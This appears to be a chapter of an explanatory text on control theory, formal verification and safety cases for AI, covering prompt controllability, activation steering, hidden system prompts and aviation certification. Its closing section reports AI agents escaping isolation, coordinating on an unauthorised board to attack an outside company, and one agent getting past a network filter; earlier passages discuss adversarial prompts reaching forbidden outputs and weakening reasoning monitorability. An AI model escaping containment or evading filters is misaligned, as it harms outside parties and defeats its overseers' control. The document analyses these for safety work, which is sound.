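Some language models, such as Mamba, summarise the text in a numerical state of fixed size. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) defines controllability and observability for that state, and scores each token by its influence on all later outputs, much as an observability Gramian does. The paper quotes a rank test for constant matrices, but Mamba's matrices change with the input. A result therefore holds only for the text tested, as with the Gramians of the learned circuit.

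### Steering a model with a prompt

In the first formal treatment, *Taming AI Bots* (May 2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues define a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained function treats as equivalent. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with at least a small probability, and that under further conditions a suitable prompt reaches it almost certainly. A skilled adversary could then steer the model to any meaning, although the designer could change how the software picks tokens to keep the text away from unwanted meanings. They offer no experimental evidence for the argument itself, on the grounds that anyone can refute a faulty deduction by logic alone. The conclusion depends on their assumptions about what "well-trained" means.

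In October 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested how well short prompts could control the next token produced by Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. They took passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make the model continue it with a chosen token. The search succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that came next in the original text, and at least 85 per cent of the time for the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

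"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" calls a model k-ε controllable on a dataset if prompts of at most k tokens fail to produce at most a fraction ε of the target tokens. Its 97 per cent result corresponds to k = 10 and ε = 0.03. A successful search proves that a token is reachable, but a search can miss a prompt that works, so the true percentages may be higher. The experiment tested only one generated token at a time, on models that are now three years old.

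Proving that an output is unreachable takes a different argument, which Bhargava and colleagues found for self-attention, the component through which tokens exchange information. The fixed text contributes a vector to the component's output, and part of that vector may point away from the target. The prompt has to cancel this part, but each prompt token can contribute at most γ, a limit that depends on the size of the weights. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the target is unreachable with k prompt tokens if the part to be cancelled is longer than kγ. If its length is 5 and γ is 0.4, twelve tokens are too few, because 12 × 0.4 = 4.8. Thirteen might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The result applies to a single attention component, whereas a full model stacks many of them with other calculations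 in between.

### Estimating the controllable outputs

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, January 2026), an Apple-led paper, presents a method that needs no access to the model's weights. The method treats each exchange of messages as one time step. The output is a measured property of the reply, such as its length or formality.

The reachable set from a given starting prompt contains every output that some sequence of user messages can produce by a given turn. A model is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting prompt. This requirement is strict, so Cheng and colleagues also define the α-controllable set, which contains the outputs reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting prompts. For example, if a sentence length is reachable from three of four starting prompts, it is in the set for α = 0.25.

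Random sampling will usually miss outputs that almost never occur. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the outputs into N bins, and count a bin as reachable only if randomly drawn user messages lead to it with probability at least p. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw k starting prompts at random.
2. From each one, run m conversations with randomly drawn user messages and record which bins occur.
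3. Keep the bins that occurred from all k starting prompts.

The first bound gives the number of conversations per starting prompt. All m conversations miss a given reachable bin with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one of N bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below an allowance δ_R, the algorithm needs at least N conversations and

m ≥ ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 − p)

With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.05, the required number of conversations is 104. A hundred bins would require only 149. Rare outputs require many more conversations, because the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/p.

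The second bound gives the number of starting prompts:

k ≥ ln(ε δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

Here δ_C is the accepted risk that the sample of starting prompts is misleading, and ε limits the total weight of bins kept by mistake, where a bin's weight is the fraction of starting prompts that reach it. With α = 0.1 and δ_C = ε = 0.05, the algorithm needs 57 starting prompts. A bin that fewer than 90 per cent of starting prompts can reach will rarely be kept, since the chance that all 57 sampled prompts can reach it is below 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25 per cent.

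The 57 reachable sets all have to be right at the same time, so the joint confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ. This makes an ordinary-looking 5 per cent allowance on each set worthless:

| Allowance on each reachable set | Conversations per starting prompt | Conversations in total | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 149 | 8,493 | 71% |
| 0.05% | 194 | 11,058 | 92% |

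Making the allowance 100 times smaller less than doubles the work, because m depends only on the allowance's logarithm. For 95 per cent overall, 62 starting prompts with 201 conversations each are enough, or 12,462 conversations in total. The paper's software chooses the two allowances to keep this total small.

Cheng and colleagues also checked the first bound on a real model, Gemma3-4B. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution and ran the sampling procedure 200 times at different sample sizes. About 40 conversations were enough for 95 per cent confidence, compared with the 104 the bound requires. The bound was cautious here, but other models and tasks may need more than 40.

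### Asking for a formal story

In the main experiment, three language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, had to write a story with a requested formality between 0 and 1. Mistral-7B supplied the opening prompts. A neural classifier scored each reply, and if the score was wrong, the next message gave the model its score and said whether the reply was too formal or too informal. A conversation lasted up to five turns, and a requested formality counted as reached if a reply scored within 0.1 of it.

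None of the three models was fully controllable without examples in the first message. With five example sentences at different levels of formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Feedback sometimes brought the output close to the target. When asked for 25.65 per cent formality, Qwen3-4B first produced a sentence that scored 12.27. After being told that this was too informal, it produced one that scored 25.24. In many other conversations, the correction overshot the target.

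A model can be able to produce every level of formality and still miss the level the user asked for. In a separate test of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, again without examples, the larger models could reach more of the range, but even the largest missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average. A model that always wrote at a formality of 0.5 would also miss by 0.25, and one that chose its formality at random would miss by 0.33. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores rise with the requested level, so it does respond to requests, but it follows them poorly.

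The gap is even wider for image generators. When asked for images with a given colour saturation, FLUX-s and SDXL covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. As with Kalman's definition, each level can be reached by some request, but the user cannot tell which one.

A model can fail the test even if it usually does what the user asks. Given examples, SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as requested, but it was not controllable on that task. The algorithm drops an output if even one of the sampled starting prompts never produces it.

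All the language models tested are small by current standards, and the guarantee does not extend to models that nobody sampled. Controllability improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, so the largest models would plausibly do better on these tasks. The guarantee also no longer applies if a company changes the request template, the scoring method or the kind of starting prompt, and the company then has to run the conversations again.

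### What the guarantee leaves out

Cheng and colleagues write that an output missing from the estimated reachable set is unreachable with the stated confidence. The theorem supports the weaker claim that randomly drawn messages produce the output with probability below p. If a harmful reply occurs in 1 per cent of conversations, a sample of 104 conversations will miss it 35 per cent of the time, and a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce it 10,000 times a day.

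Lowering p helps, but it takes more conversations than the paper's example indicates. For a toxicity test with eight bins and p = 0.001, the paper gives 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. The lower number seems to come from mixing two kinds of logarithm. With only 2,204 samples, the bound guarantees 12 per cent confidence instead of 95.

No realistic sample size protects against an attacker, because attackers do not choose messages at random. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 6.25 × 10¹⁸ four-token messages. Suppose that exactly one of them makes the model produce a forbidden output. With ten bins and a 5 per cent allowance, the bound then requires about 3 × 10¹⁹ conversations. An attacker with access to the weights may find the message in far fewer attempts by using gradients to guide the search, as in the prompt-optimisation methods that Bhargava and colleagues describe.

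The second theorem also has a gap. Cheng and colleagues' proof treats each estimated reachable set as exact, but the algorithm keeps a bin even if it occurred only once. Suppose random messages produce some output with probability 6 per cent from four-fifths of starting prompts and 4 per cent from the rest. With p = 0.05, only four-fifths of starting prompts count as reaching that output, so it does not belong in the controllable set for α = 0.1. But if the algorithm runs 194 conversations from each of 57 starting prompts, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the output will occur at least once from every prompt. The estimated controllable set is then too large, and the theorem's 92 per cent confidence does not hold.

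The estimate can also be too small, although the paper states that it has no false negatives. An output that exactly 95 per cent of starting prompts can reach belongs in the set for α = 0.1, but the chance that all 57 sampled prompts can reach it is only about 5 per cent, so the algorithm will nearly always drop it. It is safest to read the result as a list of the outputs that occurred at least once from every sampled starting prompt.

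### Correcting the activations

Engineers can also steer a model by changing its weights or its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Nosrati and colleagues conclude in their survey that most steering methods lack formal guarantees. One exception is linear semantic control (LiSeCo). For each layer, engineers train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts some property of the text, such as toxicity, and set a limit on its score. While the model generates text, LiSeCo checks the score at every layer and, if the score is over the limit, makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back within the limit.

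For a layer with two activations, let the score be three times the first plus four times the second, with a limit of 5. The activations (2, 1) score 10, so LiSeCo adds (−0.6, −0.8), and the result, (1.4, 0.2), scores exactly 5. The safety filter for the braking car uses the same idea and has a similar weakness. LiSeCo's guarantee covers only the probe's score, so if the probe gives a toxic sentence a score within the limit, LiSeCo will not correct it.

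### What the text reveals about the state

In 2024, Liu and colleagues studied observability and proved that an observer who sees the generated tokens can reconstruct the current token state if the software picks tokens by a deterministic rule. Every generated token enters the window, so the observer knows the last t tokens in it after t steps and the whole window after c steps, where c is the window's length in tokens.

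An observer can know a language model's current state without knowing the prompt that started the conversation. With a context window of four tokens, two different opening prompts might lead to the same four generated tokens. The observer then knows the state exactly but cannot tell which prompt was used. An observer who sees the full context from the beginning does not have this problem, and one who also has the weights can recompute every activation in the network.

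Companies that offer chatbots often put a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see, in front of the conversation. Part of the state is then hidden. Liu and colleagues tested whether users could work out the hidden part from the replies. They gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B a range of hidden inputs, combined them with user prompts taken from film reviews, and compared up to 100 generated tokens. The table shows the largest share of internal trajectories that produced identical text:

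| Hidden input | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary token | 35% | 20% |
| The average of ten random token vectors | 70% | 15% |
| A memory setting between 1 and 20 | about 80% | about 30% |

In the last row, the setting determines how much of the model's previous output the software feeds back through the hidden input. The user's prompt also affects which hidden inputs can be told apart. On GPT-2, with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, an optimised user prompt cut the largest indistinguishable group to about 1 per cent of the total. No reply to that prompt can separate the roughly ten tokens in this group.

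These models are old, and a single hidden token is a poor imitation of a real system prompt, which may run to many sentences. The result may be partly because one token often makes no difference to the reply. A long set of instructions would normally have more visible effects on the text.

An instruction can stay hidden if it applies only in rare cases. Suppose a system prompt contains the extra line "answer in French if the user mentions Paris". Until a user mentions Paris, the replies may be identical to those given without that line. A message that mentions Paris would reveal the difference, but ordinary conversations may never include one. The practical remedy is for the provider to disclose the system prompt, or at least show it to an auditor.

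Random token selection makes the observer's task harder because each reply is only one sample from many possible replies. Even unlimited samples may not help. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) notes that two systems with different internal dynamics but the same output distribution cannot be told apart from their outputs.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning tokens go into the context window, so they are part of the state. If the provider shows users only the answer or a summary, the reasoning is another hidden part of the state, and the full-context result no longer applies to the user.

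Even when every token is visible, the text may not show how the network arrived at its answer. Suppose two models multiply 17 by 24, and both write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. One model adds the two intermediate results, while the other has memorised the answer and would give it even if the preceding lines were different. Because their transcripts are identical, a reader cannot tell from them which model did the addition.

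An experiment can tell the two models apart. If a tester changes 68 to 78 in the text and lets both models continue, the first will answer 418 and the second 408. The tester must be able to edit the reasoning, which an ordinary user can't do. The result also covers only the cases tried, because a model may rely on its written steps for a hard sum and not for an easy one.

For human oversight, the useful property is monitorability, which is how well someone reading the model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing or is about to do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of its models' reasoning had declined. The reconstruction theorem would hold even if nobody could interpret the model's reasoning, because it concerns which tokens are in the window, not whether they describe the computation. A monitor that depends on written reasoning therefore needs to be tested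 separately, and retested for each new model.

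## What a proof contributes to a safety case

Whoever approves a machine for use has to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a theorem about a closed loop and a failure rate estimated from test runs. The usual way to combine them is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A proof supports one claim in that argument. Its assumptions become further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

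### A safety case for collision avoidance

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a neural network that steers a drone away from other aircraft. The main claim is that the drone comes within 500 feet of another aircraft no more often than some agreed rate. The supporting claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Under the assumptions below, the drone stays at least 500 feet from the other aircraft | Reachability proof for the closed loop |
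| The onboard computer issues the commands that the proof allows for | Bound on rounding error, plus tests on that computer |
| Distance readings are wrong by at most 50 feet | Flight recordings |
| The drone starts each turn within one second | Flight tests |
| The other aircraft turns by at most 1 degree per second | Radar records of local traffic |
| Only one other aircraft is nearby | Operating limit: fly only where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart |
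| The drone flies at the speeds the proof covers | Operating limit, enforced by the autopilot |

The manufacturer also has to justify the figure of 500 feet. The justification depends on factors such as wake turbulence, which the verifier does not model.

Let q be the probability that an encounter breaks at least one assumption. The proof rules out a violation of the 500-foot limit whenever the assumptions hold, so

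P(violation) ≤ q × P(violation, given a broken assumption) ≤ q

If 3,000 recorded encounters break no assumption, then q, the probability that an encounter breaks one, is at most about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But if the drone had flown 3,000 encounters without a violation, the manufacturer could have claimed the same limit on the probability of a violation without a proof.

A proof therefore helps most when its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusion. The distance sensor and the autopilot are used on every flight, whereas encounters are rare. About 1,700 hours of ordinary flying contain 300,000 stretches of 20 seconds. If the sensor stays within its limit in every stretch, and the stretches are independent, the chance of a larger error during a 20-second encounter is at most about 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer has to allow for the fact that stretches from the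 same flight are not really independent, and that the sensor may do worse in a hard turn than in level flight.

The behaviour of other aircraft can be observed only in encounters, so the assumption about it will probably remain the weakest. If radar records show that at most 0.1 per cent of encounters involve a sharp turn, better sensor data will hardly change the total. The manufacturer can try to prove the property for sharper turns, which would remove those cases from q. Alternatively, simulations might show that at most one sharp turn in 50 leads to a violation, which would lower that part of the risk to 1 in 50,000, provided the simulator is accurate.

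The limits also have to hold jointly, so three of them at 95 per cent confidence may give only 85 per cent overall.

### Why aviation needed new rules

Aviation standards for software assume that engineers write requirements first and can trace every piece of code back to one. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neural networks don't fit this process because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The usual measure of test coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, also becomes useless. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage.

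The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements and works on data it has not seen. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 turns this into a long list of objectives for applicants.

One objective in EASA's paper is to verify that the installed network remains stable throughout its operating domain when its inputs fluctuate, for instance because of sensor noise. This is close to local robustness, which network verifiers can prove. Another objective is robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera. EASA expects test cases for this objective. Testing seems to be the only option, since no formula describes all the pictures a camera may take in snow. Applicants must also test the network on the hardware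 that will run it.

EASA permits formal methods but does not require them. In 2023 it worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which found that formal methods can check stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The demonstration used a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, for maintenance staff on the ground, and it involved no closed loop. The project concluded that the tools still need to scale better. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods, run-time monitors and automated generation of test data among the techniques being explored as acceptable evidence.

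### The state of the rules in late 2026

EASA has not finished its rules for AI in aviation. The European Union's AI Act does not apply all its high-risk requirements directly to civil aviation and relies on aviation law to include them, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. EASA published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not yet responded to them in September, and that a second proposal would follow.

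In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Earlier issues covered systems that assist people or work alongside them.

The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), its committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot in August 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

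The first edition of the draft standard will leave out most of what a learned controller would need. Aviation standards grade components by how much harm a failure could do, with level A for catastrophic failures and lower levels for less serious ones. The draft covers nothing above level C, and EASA likewise plans to accept no learned components at levels A or B at first. Manufacturers normally develop the collision-avoidance logic on today's airliners to level B, so a learned replacement would probably fall outside the standard, however good its proof. The draft also covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that stop learning before use. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

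The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Collins submitted the network's design and intended use, a description of its training data and process, and test results.

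The FAA is also concerned that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants evidence about measurable characteristics of the deployed network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes. A bound from a verifier is evidence of this kind, provided it covers the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. So although the FAA has no general requirement for proofs, its approach may give them more weight than a process standard would.

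Another option could be to add a supervisor that monitors the learned component. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year American project, examines run-time assurance and contingency plans as ways to limit the risk from a learned component, but concludes that assurance methods and certification still need significant advances. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction in assurance level merely because the learned component is part of a larger system, so a developer can't treat the network as less critical just because a supervisor monitors it.

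Verification tools also need assurance. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. The same reasoning would favour network verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check.

### A world model for general-purpose AI

A collision-avoidance network performs one task and controls a plant whose equations are known. It is much more controversial whether a proof could play a similar role in a safety case for general-purpose AI, which may write software, advise a laboratory or negotiate with a customer.

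*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. For the drone, these components are the equations of flight, the 500-foot rule and the reachability tool.

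The requirement on the world model is the difficult one. The model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification, over-approximating them conservatively where feasible. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has supported this research through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple.

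Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that adequate world models are out of reach for the threats that worry people most. Suppose the specification is that an AI system's advice to a laboratory never leads to an epidemic. The world model would need equations for how a new virus behaves in the body and how people respond to an outbreak, and data on who is immune and who travels where. Nobody has such equations, and an error in any of them could invalidate the result.

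Specifications are also a problem. An engineer can write "stay 500 feet apart" as a set of states, but "do not manipulate the user" has no such definition. If a developer uses a trained classifier's score instead, the proof covers only that score, as with LiSeCo's probes.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies in part that the world model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The braking-car proof, for instance, needs no model of the engine, because a limit on the braking rate is enough. Over-approximation can also cover effects that nobody understands in detail by allowing every outcome that might be possible.

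That reply is convincing for narrow tasks but much less so for open-ended ones. If an AI system can only set the output of ten power stations, engineers can list what its commands can do. But if it talks to people, a conservative world model has to include the possibility that a message persuades a reader to do something terrible. With no limit on what a message can cause, only a system that never sends one satisfies the specification. Likewise, the supervisor of the robot behind a door with no lock could guarantee safety only by never letting the robot start.

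A probabilistic guarantee still depends on the world model. If the risk is one in a million according to the model, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, the overall risk could be as high as about 1 per cent. The verifier cannot calculate the chance of such an omission, because it concerns what is missing from the model. Better measurements can reduce that chance for a machine in a factory, but it's not clear what one would measure for the long-term effects of advice given to millions of people.

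### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem (1953) as proof that nobody can verify advanced AI. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever output the command "open the valve". For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs "open the valve". Q outputs the command exactly when P halts. An algorithm that could decide this for every program could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

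The theorem rules out only an algorithm that gives the correct answer for every program. It allows one that answers correctly for many programs and returns "unknown" for the rest, as sound verifiers do. It also allows a proof about one particular program, and programmers can design a program to make that proof easy. For example, a small program can wait at most 50 milliseconds for a neural network's command, use zero if none arrives, and clip the result to between −1 and 1. The proof that its output stays in that range, whatever the network computes, takes a few lines.

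Undecidability does not arise for an ordinary feedforward network. The network performs a fixed number of operations on numbers with finitely many digits, so in principle one could try every input. Five single-precision inputs have up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so trying them all would take far too long in practice. The undecidable questions about closed loops came from letting the loops run forever with unlimited precision.

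Much larger programs than the clipping example have proofs. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, an operating-system kernel, match a formal specification. A kernel is the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware. The proof assumed that the compiler, some assembly code and the hardware were correct. They also designed the kernel with the proof in mind, which is very different from training a large network and then looking for a proof. Rice's theorem doesn't show that general-purpose AI is unverifiable, but it gives no reason to expect that looking for a proof after training will work.

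### Agents that were not isolated

The objection about world models should be weakest where the world consists of computers, because people designed them and know their rules. Even there, an assumption about the environment can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

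METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

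The incident shows how a safety argument that relies on isolation fails when the agents are not isolated. Even a rigorous proof that an agent can do no harm inside a closed environment would have had no bearing on what these agents did to a company outside it. The incident did not refute a formal proof of isolation, because nobody had claimed to have one.

Exchanging messages would also have undermined a statistical argument, because it means the agents are not independent. In the worst case, all 1,200 agents count as a single run.

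Isolation is better suited to proof than most properties of AI systems, because one can define it by which programs may send data where. But such a proof would apply only to a stated configuration of machines, accounts and connections. If an administrator later adds a connection, or a permitted service passes messages on, the installed system no longer matches the model. The safety case would therefore need regular checks of the actual configuration and a monitor for traffic that should not exist, much as the drone's case needs flight recordings.

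In August, OpenAI said it was tightening its sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), network access and permissions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs of the most capable models continue.

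In a safety case for a training run, the claims that can last for the whole run are about what surrounds the network, such as which systems it can reach, who can stop it and how quickly anyone would notice a breach. Like the proof for a supervisor, these claims hold whatever the network does. The case can't rest on a proof about the network's weights, because every update changes them.

Barriers still need evidence that they work, and they can fail. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and that the company then stopped the run. A safety case for such a run should therefore assume that any barrier may fail, and show that another with different weaknesses would still contain the agent.
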